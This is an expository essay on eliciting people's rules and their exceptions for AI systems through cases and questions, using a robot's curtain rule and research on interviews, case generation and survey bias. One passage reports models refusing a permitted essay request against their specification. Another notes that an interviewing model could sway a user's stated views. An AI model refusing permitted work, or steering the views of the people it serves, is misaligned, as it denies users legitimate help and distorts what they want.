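Here s is everything the person has told the model, and C(s) is the time and effort she spent telling it. f stands for the verdicts she would give, f̂(s) for the verdicts the model predicts from s, and A for the average difference between the two over a range of cases. The weights α and β determine how much effort better predictions are worth. Li and colleagues call A "alignment", but it has to measure disagreement, since a smaller total is better. In the experiment, they fixed the time at five minutes and compared the predictions, without computing the sum.

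Averaging is a weakness when the rule concerns safety. If the robot exposed the resident at the window once in 500 requests and got all the others right, A would be only 0.002. An interview that missed this exception would score almost as well as one that found it.

Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid e-mail addresses. Some responded to cases, yes/no questions or open questions from GPT-4. Others wrote a description of their preferences. For the articles only, two more groups labelled existing examples. Each method had 19 to 31 people per subject.

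Afterwards, each person judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each one. If GPT-4 gave a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how much and how quickly the conversation or description raised this score.

GPT-4's questions did better than written descriptions in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. (Three formats and three subjects would make nine comparisons, so it is unclear where the tenth comes from.) No format did statistically significantly better than written descriptions for the bread. People generally found judging cases or answering yes/no questions less demanding than writing a description.

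One participant's rule for e-mail addresses left out an exception. He wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu" when he saw it. GPT-4's predictions about e-mail addresses were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information, though the difference may be due to chance.

People who wrote descriptions also overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who described the articles they liked rated their coverage at 5.3 on average, but at only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. These ratings are consistent with the gap Bond and colleagues found between the objectives people list and those they recognise, but Li and colleagues did not count the exceptions each person had missed.

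They also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's views. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after a conversation with the share who said yes after writing a description, and saw no shift. With about 30 people in a group, they could have missed a small shift, and changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The comparison also covers only verdicts given after the conversation or description, so it doesn't show whether the wording of a case influenced the verdict on that case.

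Finally, they tried simulating the participants by having a model answer in character. The simulations predicted which methods would work best for articles and e-mail addresses, but not for the bread, where a model told to follow a Kantian code of ethics was evidently not a good substitute for a person with mixed feelings about theft.

### Cases compared with questions

The three formats did well in different places:

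| Format | What GPT-4 asked about the bread | Where the format stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | May someone who can't find work steal from a large corporation to feed the family? | The only format that significantly improved predictions for e-mail addresses |
| Yes/no questions | Is it ethical to steal to feed a starving child? | Better than written descriptions for all three subjects, though not significantly for the bread |
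| Open questions | How do extreme hunger and poverty affect the ethics of stealing? | Significantly better than labelling existing examples for articles |

Cases may have helped with e-mail addresses because people are better at judging an address than at describing the format it should have. They need less help describing what they like to read. If so, cases should also help with the curtain rule, because the resident can judge a particular morning more easily than she can state every condition. But this is a lot to infer from one result with small groups.

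Of the three subjects, the ethics of stealing bread is the closest to a rule with exceptions, but there the yes/no questions hardly differ from cases. "Is it ethical to steal a loaf if you can afford it but the shop is closed?" counts as a yes/no question, although it also describes a situation and asks for a verdict. The experiment therefore can't settle whether cases bring out exceptions to moral rules better than questions do.

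The case in the table also changes several things at once: the victim is a large corporation, the thief is out of work and the bread is for a family. A plain "yes" would not show which of these mattered. The participant solved this problem by volunteering a reason. He wrote that stealing to feed his family would be fine, but stealing to get back at the corporation would not. The second half of his answer describes a motive GPT-4 had not asked about, so an interviewer should leave room for explanations even when a verdict would be enough to continue.

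Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and all their participants were English speakers in the United States. They suggested that larger models might generate better questions, and that researchers could use an explicit method to choose an informative case instead of simply telling the model to write one. Later work has mostly focused on how to choose cases.

### Choosing cases by uncertainty

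One method is to choose the case whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about what the person wants. Suppose the interviewer thinks that four versions of the curtain rule are equally likely. Either the resident accepts no exceptions, or she accepts one for being undressed, one for someone sleeping in the room, or both. *Entropy* measures this uncertainty in bits, and four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits. The *expected information gain* of a case is the amount by which her answer would reduce the entropy on average:

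| Case | Versions under which the robot opens the curtains | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| She is dressed and nobody is asleep | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |
| She is undressed and her daughter is asleep on the sofa | 1 of 4 | 0.81 bits |
| She is dressed and her daughter is asleep on the sofa | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |

The last case is best because it splits the versions evenly. Whatever she answers, one more case in which she is undressed and nobody is asleep will identify her rule. A case that combines both reasons is less informative, which supports the earlier advice to introduce one concern at a time.

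The calculation can only compare rules that someone has already thought of. If the interviewer adds a case in which the resident is dressed, nobody is asleep and the robot is holding her up, the robot should open the curtains under all four versions. The expected gain is zero, although this case might reveal an exception that nobody has considered.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list ten features that might affect which news articles someone wants to read, such as whether the article discusses science. A statistical program tracked how much each feature seemed to matter to the person and chose the comparison expected to be most informative. GPT-4 then put the comparison into words and wrote an example for each side. With about 40 people per method, the program's comparisons led to better predictions than those GPT-4 chose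 on its own. But the comparisons covered only those ten features, so they could not reveal a preference that depended on anything else.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) points out that asking someone to label an example is just one kind of question, so choosing a case is part of the wider problem of choosing what to ask. This helps to explain how one calculation can rank both cases and questions.

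It would be simpler to pick the case with the least predictable answer, but the answer may be unpredictable because the case is vague. If the interviewer says only that the resident is "not quite ready", she might picture herself with wet hair or with nothing on. Her verdict would be hard to predict but would reveal little about her rule. Expected information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the uncertainty about her answer that would remain even if the interviewer knew her rule. In *BED-LLM* (2025), questions chosen by expected information gain led to better film recommendations than questions chosen for unpredictable answers or by simple prompting. A language model played the users from 200 profiles, so this is evidence about the method but not about people.

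Uncertainty can also determine whether to ask a person at all. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that learn by watching. Someone shows the robot twice how to throw away a can but moves differently the second time, and nothing in the instructions explains why. GPT-4 compares descriptions of the two scenes, suggests hidden preferences that could explain the change, such as keeping away from electronics, and gives each a probability. The robot adopts a preference if it is clearly the most probable, and asks the person if the probabilities are spread out.

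The resident's robot could use this to find an exception in her own behaviour. If she usually opens the curtains herself at eight but leaves them closed one morning when her daughter is on the sofa, the robot has a real contrast pair to ask her about. But GPT-4 might confidently pick the wrong explanation, such as rain, and then the robot would never ask.

### Choosing cases by disagreement

Another method gives the same case to several models and keeps it if their answers differ. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to find problems in *model specifications*, documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Like the curtain rule, these documents are written by people who can't foresee every situation.

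The researchers took a list of 3,307 values that earlier work had found in conversations with Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests in which a chatbot could not fully satisfy both values. In one example, for task adherence and business optimisation, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The models also rewrote each request to favour one value or the other. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

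Twelve models answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed the twelve replies on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores, using the larger of the two values' figures. They kept requests with a standard deviation of at least 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models were three or more points apart. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

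To find out whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, they checked replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published document. Three models acted as judges and decided by majority vote whether each reply was acceptable:

| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one of five replies flagged | All five replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those on which all twelve models disagreed strongly | 60.7% | 3.6% |
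| Those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more informative because when replies differ widely, at least one should be acceptable if the document is clear and consistent. If the judges flag all five, the document may contradict itself. For example, some requests could be either dangerous or legitimate research. Helping with them broke a safety principle, and refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions.

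But the evidence comes entirely from models. Any two of the judges agreed on only about 70% of the replies, and no outside group of people decided which were acceptable. Searching for disagreement also misses mistakes that every model makes. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, violated the document's principle of presenting any point of view.

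An engineer could try the method on the curtain rule by having several models apply it to a few hundred cases, then showing the resident the cases where their answers differ. This should reveal unclear wording, such as whether a dressing gown counts as being dressed, but not exceptions that contradict clear wording. "Open the curtains whenever she asks" clearly applies even while her daughter is asleep, so models that followed it literally would all open them. To find that exception, the engineer could have the models guess what the resident would want and look for cases where their guesses conflict with the rule.

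### Varying the features of a case

Researchers can decide in advance which features should vary and have a model write a case for each combination, instead of scoring finished cases. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) starts from diagrams of what causes what in a moral dilemma. A language model turned the diagrams into templates and filled them in, producing 50 scenarios with eight versions each, or 400 items. People who judged some of the items found an action less permissible when the harm was a necessary means to the goal than when it was a side effect. The generated cases were therefore good enough for people to notice a difference that matters to them, although Fränken and colleagues say better scenarios could make such effects stronger.

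The same idea can spread cases evenly over a subject. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) crosses 50 combinations of moral concerns with four areas of life, and takes five vignettes from each of the 200 cells. For the curtains, one side of the grid could list possible reasons to refuse, such as privacy, sleep and physical safety, and the other could list people who might be in the room. The engineer could still leave out a heading that matters, but because she would choose the headings, a model that tends to produce privacy cases could not fill the interview with passers-by.

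Within each cell, though, the researchers preferred the vignettes that illustrated the moral concerns most clearly. That suits a test of whether models notice moral issues, but an interviewer would also want less obvious cases. Their method of adding irrelevant details to the vignettes is more directly useful. Two experts checked a sample of 30 and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant to the dilemma. An interviewer could use such details, like the colour of the curtains, to test whether they change the resident's verdict.

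*Blind Refusal* (2026) comes closest to generating exceptions directly. It tests whether models will help people get around rules that don't deserve obedience. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote requests for each combination of a kind of authority and a reason why a rule might not deserve obedience. Each of the 1,290 finished cases comes with a one-line description of the condition that defeats the rule. An engineer could withhold that description during the interview, then compare it with the reason the resident gives.

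The study excluded cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, because it needed situations where the rule was plainly wrong. An interviewer should keep many of the excluded cases. The resident hardly needs help deciding whether the robot should open the curtains during a fire in the street that would shatter the window, but she may need to think about whether it should open them when a visitor is merely dozing.

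### Do carefully chosen cases work better?

The most detailed test with people used images. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) helped people define vague categories, such as "healthy food", so that a model could sort images by them. Each person first divided a category into parts. The system then showed them borderline images, such as salads covered in creamy dressing, and they said whether each one belonged and explained any disagreement with the model. The system then proposed new definitions and kept the one that best matched all of that person's labels so far.

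Wang and colleagues had a language model write a varied set of search terms. Their system then retrieved real images, removed near-duplicates and sorted the rest into groups. They didn't have a language model suggest borderline cases directly because they expected it to overlook what was peculiar to each person and to describe images that didn't exist. They also avoided choosing the images about which the model was least confident, because models can be confident about images that people find ambiguous.

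To choose the next group to show, the system gave each one a score:

average usefulness so far + β × √(log t / n)

Here t is the current round, n is how often the person has seen that group, and β controls how much the system explores. Usefulness might mean the share of the model's errors that her answers corrected. The second term is large for groups she has rarely seen, so the system still tries them while returning to the useful ones. In a curtain interview, the system would ask more about people in the room if those cases kept changing the rule, but would occasionally try something else. But with only a dozen cases, it would have little data to learn from.

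Wang and colleagues ran 18 90-minute sessions with non-experts and measured how accurately the resulting definitions sorted images. They used the F1 score, which penalises both wrongly including an image and wrongly leaving one out. The score was 7.5% higher than when a model broke down the category automatically, and more than 3% higher than when people refined their definitions by hand. The smaller second figure suggests that much of the benefit came from having people think about the category at all. The images already existed, so the study shows that borderline cases help but doesn't test whether a model can write good ones.

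Other results suggest that choosing cases cleverly may add little. In exploratory tests with simulated people, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between choosing existing articles at random, for variety or by uncertainty. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model labelled items by following a definition, with or without examples attached. A model then tried to reconstruct the rule from 30 of the labels. No method of choosing the attached examples did better than picking arbitrary ones with the same kind of label. But those examples conveyed a definition that already existed. The resident's cases have to reveal conditions that nobody has written down, which an arbitrary morning is unlikely to do.

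The person could also check what the model has concluded from her verdicts. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), 450 people judged moral dilemmas. In one of three conditions, a model then described three preferences it had inferred, and people confirmed or removed each one. The resident could use this step to remove "keep the curtains closed before nine", even if all her verdicts were consistent with it.

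### What goes wrong with generated cases

The best-documented fault is repetition. In an experiment reported in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), models wrote 20,000 stories from instructions as open as "write a story", and half of the stories contained a lighthouse. Stories are not cases, but users have complained about repetitive cases too. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool that generates examples to help people find edge cases in their rules for moderating posts. One participant in its user study found that examples the tool generated together were too similar.

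*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes repetition across batches to the model's lack of memory of earlier ones, which lets it keep returning to its most probable ideas. The usual settings for making output more random vary the wording but not the ideas. Li and colleagues partly avoided the problem by including the whole conversation in every prompt. But a model could still give a hundred residents the same dozen cases in separate conversations, and all hundred rules could then lack the same exception.

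Different wording can also hide repetition. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) compares programs that write traffic situations to make a self-driving car crash in simulation. It measures variety by dividing the number of distinct kinds of collision by the number of situations run. The paper's own system scored 0.900. ChatScene, which also uses a language model, scored 0.636 because its varied descriptions often led to similar driving. An engineer should likewise count the exceptions that a set of cases could reveal, rather than the cases.

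Sorting cases into types before anyone reviews them can save some of this effort. In *Co-DETECT* (2025), a model groups the edge cases it finds in a text-labelling task, and an expert decides which types to add to the instructions.

A generator can also get wrong the rule it is supposed to test. *EDGEGEN* (2026), which creates edge cases for customer-service agents, compared rules that a model had extracted from company policies with rules listed by hand. One extracted rule limited passengers to the free baggage allowance, omitting the policy's exception that lets them bring extra bags for $50 each. If the same happened to the curtain rule, the cases would test a rule the resident never stated.

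Some combinations of features make no sense. *Blind Refusal* left 7 of the 84 cells in its grid empty because they were implausible. Individual cases can also be unrealistic, and checking them against real life is hard. For each of 30 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum, *DailyDilemmas* (2024) had people examine the three most similar dilemmas that GPT-4 had written. The researchers concluded that the values at stake matched reasonably well. Because they looked only at the closest matches, their result shows that GPT-4 can write realistic dilemmas but doesn't show that it usually does.

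The resident can correct an unrealistic case herself if the interviewer lets her. In *PolicyPad* (2025), a tool for groups who write rules for a chatbot, users can test draft rules by continuing a sample conversation in their own words. Similarly, the resident could point out that her sofa faces away from the window, then say what would happen if it didn't.

Models may also leave out sensitive cases. Zhang and colleagues report that real biological and chemical dangers are under-represented in their collection because safety measures blocked many attempts to generate them. A model might fail to produce a case about a naked woman at a window for similar reasons, and an engineer who saw only the finished cases would not know that it was missing.

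The evidence that generated cases are culturally narrow is less direct. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts on real dilemmas. Ten values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, but only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. If models draw on the same few values when they write cases, they will miss exceptions that depend on others, such as a household's customs about mourning or prayer. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing models' cases with cases supplied by people from different cultures.

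Models are also poor at predicting how a small change will affect people's verdicts, which matters if an engineer uses a model to screen cases. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models matched human judgements well on 30 moral scenarios, but not after the researchers changed a few words. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, while models rated the two about the same. People also objected to trapping stray cats but not rats. A model that predicted the same verdict for both cases in a contrast pair like these would discard one as a duplicate. An engineer can safely let a model remove cases that are identical in substance, but when two cases differ in a detail that might matter, the resident should judge both.

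## How can cases be shown without leading people to an answer?

Suppose the interviewer asks what the robot should do when the resident's daughter is asleep on the sofa. If the daughter often sleeps there, the question reminds the resident of something she already knows. If the daughter has never slept there, the resident may still say that the curtains should stay closed, because that sounds considerate. The interviewer hears the same answer either way. Vaguer cases wouldn't solve this, because it takes a specific detail to remind the resident of an exception, and that detail can also suggest an exception she didn't already have in mind.

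If someone first considers an exception because a case brought it to mind, it still counts if they accept it. But there is a problem if a different wording or order of the questions would have changed their answer.

### Reminding and suggesting

In 2006, Bent, Padula and Avins published a randomised trial of three ways to ask about side effects: an open question, an open question with a definition, and a checklist of symptoms. The patients were men with an enlarged prostate who were taking a placebo, a pill with no active drug. Those who completed the checklist reported about 20 times as many side effects as those who answered the open question alone.

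A drug can't have caused any of these symptoms, but the men didn't necessarily imagine them, since people get headaches whatever they are taking. The checklist may have reminded them of headaches they had forgotten, or led them to report tiredness they would otherwise have ignored. We can't tell from the totals how much each effect contributed.

Survey researchers have the same doubt about showing people a list of newspapers or television programmes and asking which ones they looked at. Kalton and Schuman (1982) say in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that the list increases how much people report. But some of the increase may come from people who remember actually looking at something on the list and wrongly place it in the period the survey asks about.

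In *Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events*, physicians reviewed what former hospital patients had reported. They accepted 87% of the 344 reports from questions about 11 symptoms and conditions, and 88% of the 613 from questions about four areas of care. They accepted only 9% of the 54 reports from a single question about visits after the patient had gone home. So specific questions don't necessarily produce many mistaken reports. But the physicians saw only what the patients had said in the interview, so a patient who had wrongly persuaded herself that she'd had a problem could have persuaded them too. An interviewer who asks a resident about exceptions to her own rule has even less to check the answers against, because only the resident can say whether she accepts an exception.

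### Which cases and answers to offer

The interviewer influences the resident before he says a word, by deciding what to ask about. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many experiments on survey questions, asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some people chose from five answers on a card, while others answered in their own words. Kalton and Schuman report the results:

| Answer | Chose it from the card | Gave a similar answer in their own words |
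|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours and lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat fewer |
| Something else | About 1% | Nearly 60% |

People who answered freely often mentioned pleasant work or good working conditions, which were not on the card, but hardly anyone who had the card added them. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the answers, since they matched "accomplishment" on the card with "stimulating work" in people's own words. But the new card they wrote from the free answers still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted.

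An interviewer whose cases all concern privacy could get the same result. The resident would judge each case sensibly but might never mention her daughter, because the cases suggest that the interview is about privacy.

Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) quotes a warning from Schuman and Presser's book about their experiments that the phrasing of an open question can also limit the answers in unintended ways. If the interviewer asks when the robot should refuse, the resident may not mention occasions when it should wait five minutes. Schuman and Presser also found indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes gives more valid answers than an open question. They recommended comparing the two while developing a survey, and keeping open "why" questions as follow-ups.

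The review also describes a scene from the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. A civil servant asks a colleague whether he worries about youth unemployment and teenage crime, and whether young people welcome some authority in their lives. The colleague says yes each time, and then supports compulsory national service. The civil servant next asks about the danger of war and whether it is wise to give young people guns, and the colleague now opposes national service. The scene illustrates how somebody can steer an answer with questions that all seem reasonable. The resident would be in the colleague's position if every case gave her a reason to overrule the robot's usual behaviour.

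### The order of the cases

Experiments on the order of cases often use two versions of the trolley problem. In *Switch*, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people onto a side-track, where it kills one person. In *Push*, someone pushes one person into the boxcar's path to save the five. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Philosophers rated the two actions as morally equal 54% of the time if they saw Switch first and 73% of the time if they saw Push first. For people outside universities, the figures were 53% and 68%.

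*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a repeat of the experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. The order mattered much more for Switch than for Push. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone used the victim to stop the boxcar. Push scored 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. People seem to judge Push harshly wherever it appears, and to judge Switch more harshly if they have just condemned Push.

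The same could happen with the curtains. Most people would be sure about the resident standing undressed at a window facing the street, but less sure about a visitor dozing in an armchair. If they see the clear case first, they may repeat its answer, "keep them closed", for the doubtful one.

Asking the resident to think carefully may not prevent this. In the second experiment, half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much. The order also affected philosophers who claimed expertise on the problem, and those who said they already had a stable opinion about it.

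It is less clear whether the order of cases changes the general rules that people accept afterwards. The 2012 experiment ended with a question about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that using someone's death to save others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The later experiment found no such difference (59% and 62%).

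Surveys give some reason to worry that showing people cases first could change how they state a general rule. Kalton and Schuman discuss two surveys, one on abortion and one on driving standards, in which people's answers to a general question depended on whether a specific question came before it. The order didn't affect their answers to the specific question. So if the interviewer wants the resident's own first wording of her rule, he should ask for it before showing her his cases.

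These results probably overstate the risk for ordinary cases. Schwitzgebel has said that he and Cushman were partly trying to make the effect large, to see whether it spread to people's principles. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* describes contrary evidence that people's intuitions don't vary considerably between groups and situations, which surprised its author. But the interviewer can't know in advance which of his cases will produce judgments as easy to shift as those about Switch.

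### Loaded wording and invitations to agree

A description can change a verdict even when the facts stay the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later experiment also included a choice between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read the same choice in terms of deaths, so that 600 people die under the first programme. The experiment also included a similar choice about a nuclear accident, worded in the same two ways. In the first of these choices that they saw, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when they read about people saved, and 79% when they read about deaths. Among the other participants, 43% and 83% did.

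One explanation for the effect of wording is that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than the researchers intended. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording affected people's second choice less, after they had seen the opposite description. Either way, an interviewer may get a different verdict by writing "the robot disobeys her" than by writing "the robot leaves the curtains closed".

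Words like "forbid" and "allow" need particular care in a safety rule. In 1940, the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54% said yes. He asked others whether it should allow them, and 75% said no. Effortmark notes that Schuman and Presser found the same asymmetry three times in the 1970s, but that it doesn't appear on every subject. The resident might therefore say no when asked whether to forbid the robot to open the curtains at night, and also say no when asked whether to allow it.

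Some emotive details are facts that matter, so it would be a mistake to strip them all from a case. If the resident is crying, that shows how distressed she is. "Passers-by stop to stare" makes refusal sound right, but it also adds a fact to "the window faces the street". The interviewer should include such details only when he wants to know whether they change the interviewee's verdict, and he should use a contrast pair to find out.

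Some people also tend to agree with an answer that a question proposes. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 59.6% agreed. They asked another group whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and only 43.2% disagreed. If wording made no difference, the second figure would be at least as large as the first, because people who blame both equally would reject both statements. Schuman and Presser still came to think that the tendency to agree was less clear-cut than other researchers had claimed, and that it depended on the statement and on people's education.

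People also answer questions about things they know nothing about. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of, about 30% of people gave an opinion. When the question included a "no opinion" option, 10% or fewer did. The researchers thought that people guessed what each law was about from its name, then responded sensibly to their guess. The resident might do the same if the interviewer asked whether the robot should open the curtains while it is "recalibrating". An "I don't know" option reduces such guesses, but it also makes it easy for her to skip a hard case.

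### Who is asking

The resident may also try to give an answer that the interviewer will approve of. In surveys, more people regularly say they voted than election returns show, which Kalton and Schuman attribute to people's wish to present themselves well. If the interviewer is an engineer and she assumes he knows how robots ought to behave, she may look for the verdict he seems to expect. She would see less of his reactions if she read the cases and wrote down her answers alone. *The Science of Asking Questions* suggests that people who read the questions themselves may also be less affected by the order of the questions.

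A language model that replaces the engineer can also influence the resident's answers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed, as judged by 500 other people, and shifted their own answers in a later survey. An interviewing model could have a similar effect without arguing with the resident. If she says "keep them closed" and the model suggests "because privacy matters more than obedience" as her reason, she may adopt it, and the engineer would then build a much broader exception than she had in mind.

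Li and colleagues detected no overall shift in people's views after GPT-4's interviews, but their groups were small, and models have become far more persuasive since then. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those systems were set to persuade, which an interviewing model should not be. A sensible precaution is to have the resident give her verdict and reason in her own words before the model summarises anything.

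### Measuring the difference with foils

An interviewer can estimate how readily the resident agrees by including implausible exceptions, such as the colour of the curtains, much as Bond and colleagues included a bogus objective. If a new way of asking only reminds her of exceptions, she should accept more of the plausible ones but no more of the implausible ones. If it pushes her to agree, she will probably accept more of both.

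Suppose a resident judges eight cases that contain plausible exceptions and four that contain foils. When the interviewer asks "What should the robot do?", she accepts six of the exceptions and one foil. When he asks a similar resident "Surely the robot should refuse here?", she accepts seven exceptions and two foils. The pushier wording leads to one more plausible exception being accepted, but also one more false one.

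Psychologists combine the two rates into a single score called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the *hit rate*, the share of plausible exceptions she accepts, and F is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of foils she accepts. The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of one half gives 0, three quarters gives 0.67 and one quarter gives −0.67.

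| | "What should the robot do?" | "Surely the robot should refuse here?" |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions accepted | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Foils accepted | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| z(H) | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| z(F) | −0.67 | 0 |
| d′ | 1.35 | 1.15 |

The formula comes from a simple model of how people decide. Each case gives the resident some feeling that the robot should refuse, and she says so if the feeling is strong enough. The strength of that feeling follows one bell curve for exceptions and another of the same width for foils. The score d′ is the distance between the middles of the two curves, so it measures how well she tells exceptions from foils. If she accepted both kinds equally often, d′ would be zero.

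The model also shows how far a question lowers her threshold for saying "refuse". The threshold is −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), where zero is the midpoint between the two curves. It is 0 for the neutral question and about −0.57 for the pushier one. In this example, the pushier wording mostly makes her more willing to say "refuse", but it also makes her slightly worse at telling exceptions from foils.

With samples this small, the scores only illustrate the method. If the second resident had rejected one more foil, her d′ would have been 1.82 instead of 1.15, and the pushier wording would have looked better. Each score in the table has a standard error of roughly 0.8, which is four times the difference between them. About 140 people would have to judge these 12 cases under each wording for a difference of 0.2 to be about twice its standard error, and even that ignores the differences between people.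 The formula also fails when someone accepts all of the exceptions or none of the foils, because z is then infinite. Researchers often correct for this by adding 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total number of cases. The score is useful for comparing ways of asking across many people, but it can't show whether one resident's exceptions are genuine.

The foils have to be believable. Hardly anyone would keep the curtains closed because they are blue, however hard the interviewer pushed, so a set of absurd foils would make any wording look safe. A better foil might be that the neighbours have just painted their front door, which sounds as if it could matter. But a believable foil may be a real exception. The resident might have a good reason to accept this one if the smell of paint gives her a headache and the robot always opens the window with the curtains. The interviewer should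 then add her exception to the rule and replace the foil in later interviews, but still report the original count, because if he excused every foil that somebody accepted, he would never record a false alarm.

Some ways of asking might improve both rates at once. Kalton and Schuman describe a small study of media use in which interviewers told people to answer carefully, gave them feedback on their answers and had them promise to be accurate. Of these people, 86% said they had watched television the previous day, compared with 66% in an ordinary interview. But only 38% said they had read the editorial page, compared with 55%, and they reported reading 2.9 books in three months instead of 5.3. The researchers expected people to underreport television and overreport reading, so they took both changes as signs of more truthful answers. General pressure to say yes would have raised all the figures.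 But the researchers had no independent record of what anyone had watched or read, so their interpretation depends on their assumption about which way people err.

### A protocol

The interviewer can build these precautions into the interview:

| Step | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for her own exceptions before showing any cases | His cases can't have suggested what she lists | She may feel bound by what she has said |
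| Show cases that favour the rule as well as cases that strain it | She can't assume that the answer is always "refuse" | More cases to judge |
| Include foils | They show how readily people accept whatever he mentions | Time spent on cases that should add nothing to the rule |
| Put the cases in random order | He doesn't choose which case sets the tone | He can't build each case on her last answer |
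| Ask "What should happen, and why?" | The question proposes no answer, and her reason shows what the verdict depends on | Slower answers, which somebody has to interpret |
| Ask again later | A verdict that depended on the order or wording may change | A second interview |

Asking for the list first also helps because seeing examples can make it harder for people to think of their own. However, Baron and Leshner's results suggest that people who state a rule first may admit fewer exceptions. The interviewer can reduce this effect by calling her rule a first draft. With enough residents, he could have some judge the cases first and see whether they accept more exceptions.

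A case that favours the rule gives the robot a strong reason to obey it, such as the resident needing daylight to read the label on her medicine. If she tells the robot to keep the curtains closed even then, she may have stopped reading the cases closely. If each case takes two minutes, eight that strain the rule would take 16 minutes. Adding four that favour it and four foils would bring the total to 32 minutes, which is a lot to ask of someone who tires easily. An interviewer who sees many residents could give each of them only one or two foils and combine the results.

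The evidence that order affects people's verdicts is stronger than the evidence for any remedy. Randomising the order keeps it from pushing a group's average verdict in one direction, but each resident still sees her cases in one particular order. To find an individual's rule, the interviewer should repeat the doubtful cases on another day, after different cases. Some cases, such as her distress at a refusal and the contrast pairs, depend on her earlier verdicts, so they have to come after the main set, which he can still randomise.

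Advice about question wording has the most direct evidence, because survey researchers have repeatedly given different versions of a question to comparable groups. Most of their questions were about politics and work, and they could usually show that the wording affected people's answers, but not which version was right. In an interview about the curtains, "What should happen, and why?" should leave room for "it depends" and "I don't know". If the person says it depends, the interviewer should ask what it depends on, because the answer may be the condition missing from the rule.

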